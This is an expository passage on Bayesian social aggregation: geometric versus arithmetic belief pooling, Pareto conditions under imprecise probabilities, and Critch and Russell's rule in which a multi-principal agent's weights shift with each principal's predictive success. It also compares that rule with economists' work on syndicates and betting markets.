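On the ex post approach, the aggregator follows the candidates' unanimous preferences about outcomes, or about lotteries with known chances, and ranks all other acts by its own probabilities, so it never uses the candidates' beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention several economists who, between 1969 and 1981, noticed that an allocation can be Pareto optimal by people's own beliefs and still leave them with risks they could have shared. These economists distinguished this ex ante efficiency from various ex post versions.

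If the condition covers lotteries, Harsanyi's theorem still makes the aggregator's utility function a weighted sum, but the condition places no limits on the aggregator's beliefs. With w at 0.6, the aggregator prefers a if it thinks E is more likely than not, and b if it thinks E is less likely. It could give E a probability of 0.05 or 0.95, though neither candidate's belief is that extreme. This is unsatisfactory for anyone who wants the aggregator to represent the candidates' beliefs as well as their values.

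The 2004 theorem makes the aggregator's beliefs an average of the candidates' beliefs, but averaging can discard what the candidates know. Suppose two candidates both start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for three states. Candidate 1 privately learns that the third state is false, and candidate 2 privately learns that the second is false. Both now give the first state a probability of 1/3, so any average of their beliefs does too. But their combined information rules out the second and third states, so the first must be true.

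*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance", a term taken from Mongin and Pivato. As in Mongin's urn, the candidates agree only because they have different information. Pivato and Tchouante add that we can infer this information from the candidates' beliefs by checking which states each considers impossible. An aggregator that knows enough to apply the 2004 condition can therefore also tell what the candidates have learned.

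### New evidence and geometric averages

Averaging can go wrong even when everyone learns the same thing. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a new version of the duel. The first gentleman would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a better weapon. Both value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Both then learn that they are not in state 3.

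| | Old probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | New probabilities of states 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| Old average, updated by Bayes' rule | | 0.83, 0.17 |

If the group averages the gentlemen's new beliefs, it values the duel at −0.19 and rejects it. If it instead updates its old belief by Bayes' rule, it values the duel at 0.08 and accepts it. A group that averages its members' beliefs anew each time can therefore abandon its earlier plans, even though it has learned nothing it hadn't planned for.

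The conflict arises because the gentlemen gave the evidence different probabilities, 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Bayes' rule multiplies their equal weights by these probabilities, so the updated belief is an average of their new beliefs with weights of 3 to 1. A rule with fixed weights would keep them equal. Letting the weights depend on the gentlemen's current beliefs and utilities doesn't help, because those beliefs no longer show how well each gentleman predicted the evidence. Dietrich points out that such a rule still violates Bayes' rule unless one person's beliefs get all the weight.

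Dietrich's solution is to average utilities in the usual way but to combine beliefs geometrically. The aggregator's probability for a state s is proportional to

P₁(s)^v₁ × … × Pₘ(s)^vₘ,

where the weights v₁, …, vₘ are non-negative and add up to 1. When everyone learns that some states are false, each candidate removes those states and rescales the rest. The products for the remaining states all change by the same factor, so it makes no difference whether the aggregator combines beliefs before or after the news. With equal weights, the group gives state 1 a probability of about 0.80 after the news, whichever way it calculates.

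Dietrich proves that no other kind of rule satisfies three conditions, given at least three states and fixed utilities. The aggregator must update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same event, and its preferences must vary continuously with the candidates'. It must also satisfy Pareto indifference, but only when the candidates agree on the probability of every event, not just those relevant to the acts being compared. Dietrich makes this last condition weaker than the 2004 one because people can agree about one event for conflicting reasons that involve other events, as the business partners in the previous section did. The condition doesn't apply to a and b. If the aggregator combines the candidates' beliefs about E geometrically with equal weights, E gets a probability of 0.5, and the aggregator is indifferent between the acts.

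The geometric rule also handles complementary ignorance correctly. It gives a state probability 0 if at least one candidate with positive weight does, so in the earlier example the first state gets probability 1. But the result depends on how finely we divide the states. If we had distinguished only "the first state" from "some other state", both candidates would have given the first a probability of 1/3, and so would the geometric rule.

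Ordinary averaging gives 1/3 either way, and Dietrich counts this stability in its favor. But he replies that an ideal agent would use the finest possible division into states, so the problem wouldn't arise. He adds that in practice people tend to revise their beliefs when someone points out new distinctions, so even ordinary averages aren't entirely stable.

Averaging also fails to combine independent evidence that changes the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose two candidates start by giving E a probability of 0.5, and each privately receives independent evidence that raises it to 0.8. Each piece of evidence alone makes the odds 4 to 1, so together they make them 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Both kinds of average give 0.8. To get 0.94, we have to multiply the candidates' probabilities and renormalize, giving each a weight of 1 so that the weights add up to 2.

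Other geometric rules allow such weights. According to a summary of related work by Dietrich, the constraints on the weights depend on what kind of information the group must respond to. *Support for Geometric Pooling* considers agents who start with the same beliefs and then receive private information, and compares their pooled opinion with what a Bayesian would conclude from hearing their individual opinions. Under standard assumptions, ordinary averages can match the Bayesian conclusion only in trivial cases, while some geometric rules can match it more generally.

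### Separating values from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante doubt that a theorem about welfare should prescribe how to combine beliefs, because the best way depends on how people formed them. They consider choosing the aggregator's utility function an ethical problem and choosing its beliefs an epistemic one. On this view, it is an advantage that the ex post approach leaves open how to combine beliefs.

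Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, applies the Pareto condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people observe a random process and update their beliefs. This is enough to make the aggregator's utility function a weighted sum, but Pivato finds that it places only a weak compatibility condition on the aggregator's beliefs. If evidence eventually led the two candidates to the same probability for events like *E*, their agreement about *a* would not last, because one of them would reverse its preference.

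Pivato and Tchouante use a different source of agreement, which Henri Poincaré described in 1912 to explain why people agree about roulette wheels. Two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will probably assign a probability close to 0.5 to its third decimal digit being even. For later digits, their probabilities will be even closer to 0.5. We can use sets of digits to construct sequences of acts that approach a lottery with any probabilities we like. The aggregator must follow the candidates' shared preferences only in the limit of such sequences, and this again makes its utility function a weighted sum.

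A separate condition on beliefs applies to acts with only two possible outcomes, when all the candidates prefer the same one. If the candidates have precise probabilities, this condition makes the aggregator's probability function a weighted average of theirs, which has the faults described above. But the two conditions are independent, so one can accept the first and combine beliefs in some other way. Neither condition applies to a and b, because E isn't like a late decimal digit and the candidates disagree about which outcome is better.

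### Reserved judgment

All the candidates so far have had precise probabilities. A candidate could instead have a set of probability functions, and rank one act above another only when every function in the set supports that ranking. In 2016, Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed that an aggregator that also ranks acts this way can satisfy semistrong Pareto and give every candidate positive weight if the candidates' sets have at least one function in common, which is a much weaker requirement than identical beliefs.

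Kurata and Nakamura show that the impossibility returns if the aggregator must also obey their Pareto\* condition, which forbids ranking one act at least as high as another when no candidate does. This condition is much more restrictive for acts than for lotteries with known chances.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8 the reform's expected utility is 10 for Ann, and at 0.2 it is 10 for Bob, so neither will affirm that the status quo is at least as good. Pareto\* therefore forbids the aggregator from affirming it. But if the aggregator adds their utilities with equal weights, the reform scores −40 in both states, so the status quo is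 better whatever the probabilities are.

Acts a and b raise the same problem when both candidates assign this range of probabilities to E. Neither candidate ranks b at least as high as a, but an equal-weight aggregator must, because the two acts have the same total utility in every state.

Kurata and Nakamura assume independent prospects, as Harsanyi did in his proof, and prove that other weights also fail on some pair of acts. Under Pareto\*, the aggregator can give positive weight to more than one candidate only if those candidates all have the same single probability function. Otherwise one candidate gets all the weight. Sharing a set of several functions isn't enough, because Ann and Bob can still rely on different members of it.

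The impossibility disappears if Pareto\* applies only to acts whose possible outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The aggregator's utility function is then a weighted sum of the candidates' utility functions. For any choice of one probability function from each candidate's set, the aggregator's set must also include some weighted average of the chosen functions.

For example, suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it breaks even when the first state has probability 0.7. Ann thinks the probability of the first state is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither affirms that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An aggregator whose only probability was 0.8 would affirm it, even though 0.8 is within the range of their opinions. The new requirement rules this out by making the aggregator include at least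 one probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

If each candidate has only one probability function, this rule reduces to ordinary averaging. If they share a set of several functions, the aggregator must keep the whole set and so can't have a complete ranking. The rule also follows from a condition that allows some differences in values but depends on whether the candidates' judgments would stay the same if they exchanged beliefs. The preference for a over b would not, because candidate 1 would prefer b if it used candidate 2's probability of 0.2 for E.

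A related result in Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) concerns candidates for which some probability functions are more plausible than others. Each probability function p has a tolerance c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible functions and higher for less plausible ones. A candidate ranks one act at least as high as another if, under every p, the first act's expected utility falls short of the second's by no more than c(p).

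If the aggregator has preferences of the same type and satisfies the unrestricted semistrong condition, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the candidates'. Its tolerance for each p must also be at least as large as every candidate's tolerance multiplied by that candidate's weight. Suppose candidate 1's tolerance is 0 only when E has a probability of 0.50, and candidate 2's only when it is 0.51. If both have positive weight, the aggregator's tolerance must be above 0 for every p, but the definition requires it to be 0 for some p. So the aggregator must give one of the candidates zero weight, even though both consider almost the same probabilities plausible.

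## Policies whose weights follow predictive success

An aggregator that obeys only a restricted Pareto condition ignores some unanimous preferences. It can follow all of them if it instead ranks options by a weighted sum of the candidates' own expected utilities, but its weight on candidate i in state s is then wᵢPᵢ(s). When an agent acts repeatedly and learns about the state, this weighting becomes a rule for changing how much each utility function counts.

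Critch (2017) derived the rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. His motivating examples were two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, and a couple with a domestic robot. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restated the result, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gave a shorter derivation and tested the rule in a small grid world. In these papers the candidates are principals, the parties the agent acts for, each with its own beliefs and utility function.

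### The agent's problem

All three papers describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then chooses an action. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. After a fixed number of steps the process stops, and a utility function scores the whole sequence of states. A robot finding its way around a house with a blurry camera faces this kind of problem.

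A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or probabilities for several actions, for every history of observations and actions. The agent remembers its entire history, so its action can depend on any part of it.

Each principal has its own version of the POMDP. The versions must share the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the others. The principals may disagree about everything else, including how the world starts out, how it responds to actions, how reliable the agent's sensors are, and even what states there are. Principal j evaluates a policy π by its ex ante expectation Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π], which it calculates from its own probabilities and utility function before the agent acts.

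Critch assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise one principal might treat another's opinion as evidence and change its mind during the negotiations. He also assumes that the agent can randomize once, at the start, between whole policies.

### From fixed weights to moving ones

We can treat whole policies as the options and judge whether they are Pareto-optimal by the principals' ex ante expectations. Because the agent can randomize between policies, the supporting-line result applies, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

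w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. It doesn't matter that the two expectations use different probabilities. The principals agree about the randomizing device, so mixing two policies mixes each principal's expectations in the same proportion.

This setting has finitely many deterministic policies, so we can take both weights to be positive. Critch's first paper and the 2018 paper allow zero weights because they define a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for every principal. The result also holds for more than two principals.

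The same weighted sum arises in a single decision problem that begins with the toss of a biased coin. With probability w₁ the coin selects principal 1, in which case the world behaves as principal 1 believes it does and principal 1's utility function scores the outcome. With probability w₂ the coin selects principal 2's beliefs and utility function instead. The agent never sees how the coin lands. A policy's expected score is therefore w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], so a policy maximizes the weighted sum exactly when it is optimal for an ordinary agent facing the coin problem with one set of beliefs and one utility function. Desai and colleagues point out that this construction generalizes a familiar one from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent doesn't know which of several environments it is in.

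An agent in the coin problem can learn about the coin from its observations. If principal 1 gave a high probability to what the agent has just seen and principal 2 gave it a low one, the coin probably selected principal 1. Let h be a history in which the agent took actions a and made observations o, and let Pⱼ(o | a) be the probability principal j gives to those observations if the agent takes those actions. By Bayes' rule,

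P(coin selected j | h) = wⱼPⱼ(o | a) / [w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a)].

If the policy chose some actions at random, their probabilities cancel, because the agent chose them without seeing the coin.

At each history, an optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected score given what it has observed. The denominator above is the same for every action, so we can drop it. The agent therefore maximizes

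w₁P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, action] + w₂P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, action].

These expectations depend on what the agent will do later, so we solve the problem backward. We find the best action for every possible history at the last step, then use those actions to find the best ones at the step before, and so on. The method doesn't require utilities to add up over time. If neither principal considered a history possible, both terms are zero and the agent may take any action.

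If the initial weights are all positive, a policy that maximizes this sum at every history is Pareto-optimal. Conversely, for every Pareto-optimal policy, there are some initial weights for which it maximizes the sum at every history it can reach.

The principals fix the initial weights w₁ and w₂ before the agent starts. Observations change only the current weights, wⱼPⱼ(o | a), and the initial weights and the principals' own predictions fully determine how. Critch and Russell present their theorem as showing that Harsanyi's rule fails for principals with different beliefs. That is correct if the fixed weights apply to the principals' current expectations. But the agent still maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their ex ante expectations, and it evaluates each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen.

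If the principals have the same beliefs, they give every series of observations the same probability, and we can divide both terms by it. The agent then maximizes the shared expectation of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ at every step, as Harsanyi's rule requires. The current weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about matters that never affect the agent's observations. But the agent then can't use one shared expectation, because the principals still disagree about what an action will lead to.

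### Sharing a cake

Critch and Russell's example has two principals, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Alice and Bob each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. The robot will see the color before it divides the cake.

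Suppose the robot gives the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if the robot always splits the cake equally. Both therefore prefer the policy that depends on the cake's color, even though neither cares about the color itself.

An agent that puts fixed weights on current expectations cannot carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and giving them half each scores 20. Alice can get the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob can get it only if r is at most 1/3. Whatever r is, at least one of them never gets more than half a cake and so expects at most 20. Using the color to break ties doesn't change this. At r = 2/3, for instance, the robot could give Alice all of a red cake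 and half of a green one, but Bob would still never get more than half.

The moving weights do produce the bet. If the initial weights are equal, Alice's current weight is 0.9 after the robot sees a red cake and 0.1 after it sees a green one, so it passes one threshold or the other. Other initial weights can give different policies:

| Alice's initial weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
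|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The robot makes the bet for any initial weight between about 0.18 and 0.82, so the principals don't need to agree on precise weights. But even precise weights may not fully specify a compromise. If Alice and Bob want expectations halfway between the third and fourth rows, 28 for her and 22.5 for him, the only suitable weight for Alice is 9/11. At that weight the robot is indifferent between giving Bob all of a green cake and giving him half, so Alice and Bob must also tell it how often to do each. Critch lists this among the problems to be solved in a full account of negotiation.

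Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone who holds the stakes in a bet. If Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the year may not affect anything else they do, but whoever pays out the money has to know it. In Critch's original version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will give the cake a red or a green tint. The current weights depend on the principals' predictions of what the agent will observe, so a quirk of the camera can determine who gets the cake.

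The agent may even give up some utility to find out who was right. Suppose the robot can't see the color unless it switches on a lamp, which lowers Alice's and Bob's utility by 1 unit each. With the lamp on, the bet is worth 26 to each of them, which is still better than 20. So with equal initial weights, the Pareto-optimal policy is to switch on the lamp, although neither of them cares about the color.

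Each principal expects to gain influence in this way. Alice's current weight starts at 0.5, and she expects it to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 once the robot has seen the cake. Bob expects his own weight to average 0.82 too. The weights add to 1, so the two forecasts conflict, but each follows from the forecaster's own beliefs. More generally, no principal expects their own current weight to fall.

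The shift depends on the probabilities that both principals gave to the observation. Critch imagines that Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure they won't. Suppose the two start with equal weights. If the Horsemen appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If they don't, the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's becomes 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1. Being wrong shifts the weights further against Alice than against Bob because she was more confident.

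### Smaller disagreements and repeated cakes

A disagreement doesn't always change what the agent does. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 40%. With equal initial weights, a red cake raises Alice's current weight only to 0.6, which is below 2/3, so the robot gives them half each. They both prefer this too, since the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

But small shifts can add up. Suppose a new cake arrives every day, the utilities of the cakes add up, and Alice and Bob both think the color on one day has nothing to do with the color on any other. They keep their 60–40 and 40–60 beliefs throughout. Each red cake multiplies the odds in Alice's favor by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green cake divides them by 1.5. The robot's decision therefore depends only on how many more red cakes than green ones it has seen. Alice gets the whole cake when the odds in her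 favor are above 2. A lead of one red cake isn't enough, but a lead of two makes the odds 2.25. One possible week looks like this:

| Day | Color | Red cakes minus green | Odds for Alice | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 | 1.5 | Half each |
| 2 | Green | 0 | 1 | Half each |
| 3 | Red | 1 | 1.5 | Half each |
| 4 | Red | 2 | 2.25 | All to Alice |
| 5 | Red | 3 | 3.375 | All to Alice |
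| 6 | Green | 2 | 2.25 | All to Alice |
| 7 | Green | 1 | 1.5 | Half each |

On day 6 Bob's favored color comes up, but Alice still gets the whole cake because the weights reflect the entire record.

At the start, both principals prefer this policy to getting half of every cake. Each expects a utility of 20 on the first day, 20.4 on the second and about 23 on the tenth. Each also expects to get the whole cake almost every time eventually, and Alice will if 60% of the cakes really are red. In that case, after 100 cakes her lead will typically be around 20 and the odds in her favor more than 3,000 to 1. Bob then won't get even half a cake until he has seen 19 more green cakes than red ones. If half the cakes are red, the lead rises and falls without limit, and the robot keeps switching between favoring Alice and favoring Bob.

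Alice and Bob could also learn from the cakes. Suppose that after R red cakes and G green ones, Alice gives the next cake a probability of (3 + R)/(5 + R + G) of being red, and Bob gives it (2 + R)/(5 + R + G). They start at 60% and 40% as before, but their predictions converge. When we multiply together the ratios of their probabilities for all the cakes so far, most of the factors cancel, and the odds in Alice's favor are

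(2 + R)/(2 + G).

If 60% of the cakes are red, the odds approach 1.5, and from some day on the robot always gives Alice and Bob half each. If 70% are red, the odds approach 7/3, and Alice eventually gets every cake. By then she and Bob make almost identical predictions, so they have nothing left to bet on. Bob never regains the weight he lost, because the current weights depend on all the principals' past predictions and not on how much they disagree now.

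### One hidden coin or two

An agent that averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs and keeps fixed, equal weights on their utilities gives each of them half of every cake, because it scores that division at 20 and either of the others at 15. A cake's color doesn't affect anyone's utility, so learning the proportion of red cakes never changes the agent's decision. In the 90–10 example, Alice and Bob each get 20, when both could have expected 27.

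We can describe this agent with two independent hidden coins. One selects whose beliefs are right, and the other selects whose utility function counts. The four possible outcomes correspond to the four candidates described earlier. A red cake is evidence about only the first coin. It increases the weight of both candidates that have Alice's beliefs, one with her utility function and one with Bob's, so the total weight on each utility function stays the same.

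In Critch's construction, a single coin determines both whose beliefs are right and whom the agent should serve, so evidence that Alice is right about the world is also evidence that the agent should serve her. Critch calls the coin "merely a fiction" and notes that many people would see this mixture of "is" and "ought" as a type error, since Alice and Bob may keep their beliefs and values completely separate. The coin links the two only because each principal uses its own beliefs to evaluate what the agent will do for it. Critch also speculates that a person might unknowingly act on a Pareto-optimal mixture of several outlooks. As observations shifted the weights toward one utility function, that person might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

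The restricted Pareto conditions don't require an aggregator to make the cake bet. The 2004 condition doesn't apply because Alice and Bob disagree about the color. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because no single probability of red would make both of them prefer it to half a cake. Alice would prefer the bet only if that probability were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

### Syndicates

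Economists studying how groups share risk had found the same product of weight and probability decades earlier, though Critch and Russell's survey of related work doesn't mention them. In 1968 Robert Wilson asked when one could construct "a surrogate group utility and a surrogate group probability assessment" for the members of what he called a syndicate, a group that has to make a joint decision under uncertainty and then divide the payoff.

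Suppose the group receives a total payoff x in state s, and member i's share is zᵢ. If the members divide payoffs efficiently, then

wᵢPᵢ(s)uᵢ′(zᵢ)

is the same for every member, where uᵢ′ is marginal utility, the rate at which i's utility rises with a little more of the payoff. If the product were higher for one member than for another, moving a little of the payoff to that member in state s would raise the weighted sum of ex ante expectations. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, calls this a "cake-sharing problem".

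With logarithmic utility, each member's share of the payoff is exactly proportional to its weight under Critch's rule, wᵢPᵢ(s), because the marginal utility of log z is 1/z. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility for cake, equal initial weights and their original 90–10 beliefs, and the robot could cut the cake anywhere, it would give Alice 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one, so each principal's share would equal its current weight. In Critch and Russell's example, the division jumps from half each to all or nothing because the robot has only three ways to divide the cake.

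Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give an example in which two group members disagree about the state, a number s between 0 and 1. One considers all the numbers equally likely (a probability density of 1), and the other considers higher numbers more likely (a density of 2s). If both have logarithmic utility and equal weights, the group chooses among risky projects like an individual with logarithmic utility and the average density, ½ + s. But if the second member's utility is instead the square root of their share, no single probability function and utility function can describe the group's choices in this way under the efficient division they examine.

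The logarithmic case is consistent with Mongin's impossibility theorem, even though the members have different beliefs and the group still acts like one Savage agent. The syndicate ranks only projects, which differ in the total payoff they yield in each state, and assumes that the members will divide each payoff efficiently. Mongin's aggregator must also rank the different ways of dividing a payoff.

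In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) conclude that a group whose members have different beliefs acts like one Savage agent if each member's share in each state is a linear function of the total payoff. Wilson had concluded that linear sharing is also necessary, but they conclude that it is necessary only if the group can be split into smaller syndicates in any way. Their counterexample is a three-person group that acts like one agent although its shares aren't linear. Two of its members have logarithmic utility, and the third has square-root utility and holds the average of the other two's beliefs. The first two can form a syndicate without the third, but the third can't form one with only one of them.

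Gollier relates the group's probabilities to its members' attitudes to risk. The arithmetic average of their beliefs is efficient only if they all have logarithmic utility. The geometric average is efficient only if they all have the same utility function and it has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that getting richer doesn't change their willingness to take a given gamble. In general, the beliefs of members who tolerate more risk count for more, because they bear more of the group's risk. So in a syndicate, the choice between the two averages depends on the members' utility functions, whereas for Dietrich and for the agents with private information it depended on how the members got their evidence.

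### Betting markets

In a syndicate that lasts for many periods, members' shares depend on how well they have predicted. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) describes a market in which traders with logarithmic utility and the same discount rate repeatedly bet on which of two states will occur. The price of a security that pays 1 if state A occurs equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities for A. After each period, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the state that occurred. Blume and Easley call the market "a Bayesian learner," although each trader's beliefs are fixed. The odds between Alice and Bob change in the same way as the wealth ratio.

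A central planner would reach the same result. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture on this research, describes a planner who gives two people fixed weights and divides a constant supply of goods between them, again with logarithmic utility. Each person's share at any time equals the posterior probability that a Bayesian would assign to that person's model, using the planner's weight on that person as the prior. If the two people have identical beliefs, their shares never change.

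In the long run, everything goes to the person whose beliefs are closest to the truth. The relevant distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and the probability the person gave it. If 55% of the daily cakes were red, for example, Alice's estimate of 60% would be wrong, but she would still eventually get every cake because Bob's estimate of 40% is further off.

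Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove for a broad class of economies that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and discount factors determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run. Their attitudes to risk don't matter, so they needn't have logarithmic utility. The result can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't trade every risk and the outcome need not be Pareto-optimal.

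Patience can make up for poor predictions. In the simple market with fixed beliefs, a trader's survival index is log β minus the divergence of their beliefs from the truth, where β is their discount factor. Anyone without the highest index eventually loses everything. Suppose 60% of the daily outcomes are red. Alice predicts 60%, so her divergence is 0, and Bob predicts 40%, so his is about 0.081. If Alice's discount factor is 0.90 and Bob's is 0.98, her index is about −0.105 and his is about −0.101. Bob eventually holds all the wealth, even though Alice's beliefs are exactly right, because she gives up so much later consumption in return for more now. Critch's theorem also allows discounting, but as part of the principals' utility functions, where it doesn't affect the current weights.

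Gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, betting to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, produce the same pattern. Suppose Alice and Bob each have half of the money in a betting market on the color of a single cake. Alice assigns 90% probability to red and 10% to green, and Bob assigns the reverse. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the market price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities, which is 0.5 here. At that price, Kelly betting means that Alice bets 80% of her wealth on red and Bob bets 80% of his on green. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the money, which is also her current weight in Critch's rule.

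Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a bound on how badly the market can predict. In Critch's terms, the agent in the coin problem gives any series of observations a probability of w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a), which can't be less than either term. With equal weights, this probability is at least half of what the better predictor gave the series, however long the series is and even if an adversary chose the observations.

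Some gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to following the criterion in full with less extreme beliefs, partway between the gambler's own probability and the market price. This averaging is a simple model of how Alice's and Bob's beliefs might change before they settle on a policy, while each is still learning what the other thinks. If each gives equal weight to their own probability and a market price of 0.5, their probabilities for red become 0.7 and 0.3, and they still want the cake bet. If each gives their own probability only 40% of the weight, the probabilities become 0.66 and 0.34, and they would rather have half a cake each.

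## What the shifting weights cost, and when they are justified

Under a Pareto-optimal policy, principals with different beliefs can all expect to gain influence, but they can't all be right. Desai and colleagues simulated what happens to a principal who loses influence in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of icy squares to reach a goal.

### The frozen lake

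Their version of the grid has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to an unintended neighboring square. The agent always knows where it is, but not which principal's model of the ice is right. It plans by point-based value iteration, which approximates the best policy by working it out for a limited set of belief states, here 331.

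In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off toward goal 2. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under principal 1's model and 0.8 under principal 2's, so it multiplied the odds in principal 1's favor by 1.25. Eight successes multiplied those odds by almost 6, and at frame 9 the agent turned toward goal 1.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero. If principal 1 had assigned failure a 0.1% probability, the slip would have divided its odds by 200, and 24 successful moves could have restored them.

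Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point by running 100 simulations in the world that principal believed in. In the first run, principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when its estimate began to fall sharply. In the second run, principal 1 expected no reward after the first slip. The result of the first run shouldn't have shocked principal 2, whose own beliefs implied a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that the first eight moves would all succeed.

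The theorem implies this behavior, so the experiment mainly checks that an approximate planner reproduces it in one small grid. Two reviewers of Desai and colleagues' paper wanted more varied tests, including some in which the agent couldn't see the whole state. The simulations show when a losing principal has reason to leave, but they can't show whether a person would actually leave.

### When the loser wants out

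Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. Suppose the robot sees a red cake. Bob expected a utility of 27 and is about to get nothing, so he would like to insist on half. But if either principal could insist on half after seeing the color, the robot would always have to split the cake, and each would expect only 20. Both therefore have a reason to give up that power in advance.

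Bob can't offer Alice a better policy, either. While both current weights are positive, the robot maximizes the weighted sum of the principals' current expectations, so no other policy would help one of them without hurting the other. To change the outcome, Bob would need to threaten something, such as unplugging the robot, or win Alice's sympathy.

How much Bob wants to leave depends on what he now believes. In the daily cake example from the previous section, Alice gives red a fixed probability of 60% and Bob gives it 40%. If there have been 20 more red cakes than green, Bob expects this lead to shrink by 0.2 a day, so he expects to wait 95 days for his next half cake and 110 for a whole one. He may stay if he is patient.

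*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates a trader in a similar position. He thinks a state has a 55% probability when the true figure is 50%, and he trades with someone who knows the true figure. His consumption falls on average, but he blames his losses on bad luck and expects to prosper, so a persistent mistake like his can keep the losing party in the contract.

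A principal who learns from the evidence has more reason to quit. When Alice and Bob both updated on the cakes, their predictions converged, but Bob didn't regain the weight he had lost and could no longer hope to. The economists Adrian and Westerfield find something similar in contracts between a principal and a paid agent who disagree. An early shock to beliefs can cause large differences in variable pay that last even after the beliefs have converged.

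One remedy is to limit how much anyone can lose. Blume and colleagues compare unrestricted markets with a market in which traders can only borrow and lend. The true probability is 50%, and the traders' beliefs range from 45% to 55%. In the worst case, a trader loses the equivalent of 6% to 7% of consumption in the unrestricted markets, compared with about half of 1% in the restricted one. An agent could keep every principal's current weight above some floor, but the principals would then give up part of what they expected to gain, and with a floor above one third, the robot would split every cake.

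### What the principals know about each other

Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, principals who started with the same probabilities (a common prior) can't have common knowledge that they disagree.

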